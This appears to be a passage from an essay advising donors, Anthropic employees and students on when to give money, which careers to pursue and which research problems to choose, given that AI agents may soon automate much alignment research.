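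Companies may also keep the best AI systems that do research for internal work at that point, leaving outside researchers without access. Donors would then be unable to buy this labour even if it were cheap enough for them to afford. A donor who plans to wait for better AI should therefore try to arrange access in advance, perhaps through an agreement between a company and a research institute.

### What donors can do

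For a typical small donor, the arguments favour giving most of the money now to training, independent evaluation and ways of checking AI research. The case is weaker if the donor's preferred groups already have more money than they can use well. A small donor doesn't need a large reserve for computing, because the new donors will easily be able to pay for it.

Large donors have more reason to divide their money between giving now and giving later. The first few million dollars may go to excellent projects, but the next hundred million may have to go to weaker ones until the field has more people. Donors can spend some now to bring more people into the field and keep the rest for research that agents could later do cheaply. They should hold the reserve in assets they can sell quickly and decide beforehand what would make them spend it. For example, they could release money when agents pass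 a secret test of alignment research designed by experts.

Anthropic's employees face a different calculation because the company matches their share donations. Suppose an employee with a three-to-one match borrows $1 to give today and later sells $1 of shares to repay the loan. Donating those shares later instead would provide $4, if the match covered them. If there is a 70% chance that the later money still matters, and each dollar is then worth half as much as a dollar given now, the $4 is worth $1.40 today even if the shares don't grow. Waiting is better in this case unless each later dollar is worth less than about a third as much.

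Employees and outside donors could also trade donations. An outside donor who planned to give to global health could fund alignment research this year, and in exchange an employee could promise to give the same amount to global health once the lock-up ends. Both causes would receive the planned amount, but alignment research would get its money sooner. The outside donor would bear the risk that Anthropic's shares fall or the employee breaks the promise.

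### Choosing a career

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people who work on AI risk may undervalue projects that take five years or more to pay off, such as completing a doctorate, founding a field or writing a book. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project would keep about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. Since a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, Ord guesses that a project taking 5 to 10 years would remain the best choice about half the time.

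A student who expects transformative AI sooner would reach a different answer. Suppose a student can either start work now and produce one unit of useful research a year, or spend five years on a doctorate and then produce three units a year. Transformative AI arrives after either two years or ten, and research done after that doesn't count.

| | Start now | Doctorate first |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives after 2 years | 2 units | 0 units |
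| AI arrives after 10 years | 10 units | 15 units |
| Average if the later date has an 80% chance | 8.4 units | 12 units |
| Average if the later date has a 20% chance | 3.6 units | 3 units |

The doctorate is better if the chance of the later date is above about 29%. Real doctoral students do useful research while they study, which lowers the threshold. But Ord adds that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so the same research may be worth more if done today, which favours starting now.

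Planning only for the shortest AI timelines may be a mistake, even for someone who thinks help matters most in those cases. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that work aimed at AI arriving soon also builds a research community that could turn to other problems if AI takes longer. But some work for a longer future also has to start now. The field can prepare for both, with some people taking jobs now and others starting longer training.

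The kind of training matters as much as its length. A student who learns mainly to run standard experiments could be competing with automated researchers before graduating. Judging evidence, designing tests and supervising other people's research may stay useful for longer. Students would benefit from programmes that let them practise these skills early, since the field already has too few senior researchers to supervise many newcomers.

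New donors also weaken the case for taking a well-paid job in order to donate. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, a person who gives $50,000 a year pays for a fifth of one. If new donors halve the good that each extra dollar does, that gift does as much good as a tenth of a researcher does today. Someone who would be good at alignment research could contribute more by doing it. But the world gains little if they take a job that an equally good candidate would have filled, so the advantage of doing research is clearest where there are more posts than qualified people.

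### Choosing a research problem

Researchers can ask how long their result would be useful before an AI system could produce it easily. Suppose a person would need a year to find a better training method, and agents will be able to find it in a week 18 months from now. The person's work would make the method available about six months earlier. That could be very valuable if companies use the method on important models in those six months, but otherwise the person should probably work on something else.

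Designing the test that agents will use is often a better choice. A benchmark for a failure that nobody can yet measure would let agents start work as soon as they are capable enough, and people could use it in the meantime. Researchers with access to unreleased models can also work on questions that outsiders cannot study.

Some experiments take a long time whatever tools researchers have. To find out whether safety training survives a year of real use and repeated updates, researchers have to follow a model for a year, even if AI speeds up the analysis. If they start too late, a company will have to decide whether to trust a successor model without the results.

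*Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes testing future AI systems on unpublished projects. Researchers could also save material for these tests by keeping some of their notes and results private. Once results are public, developers may train new models on them, which makes it much harder to tell whether an agent has worked out the answer or remembered it. Keeping results private delays publication, so it makes most sense for results that nobody urgently needs.
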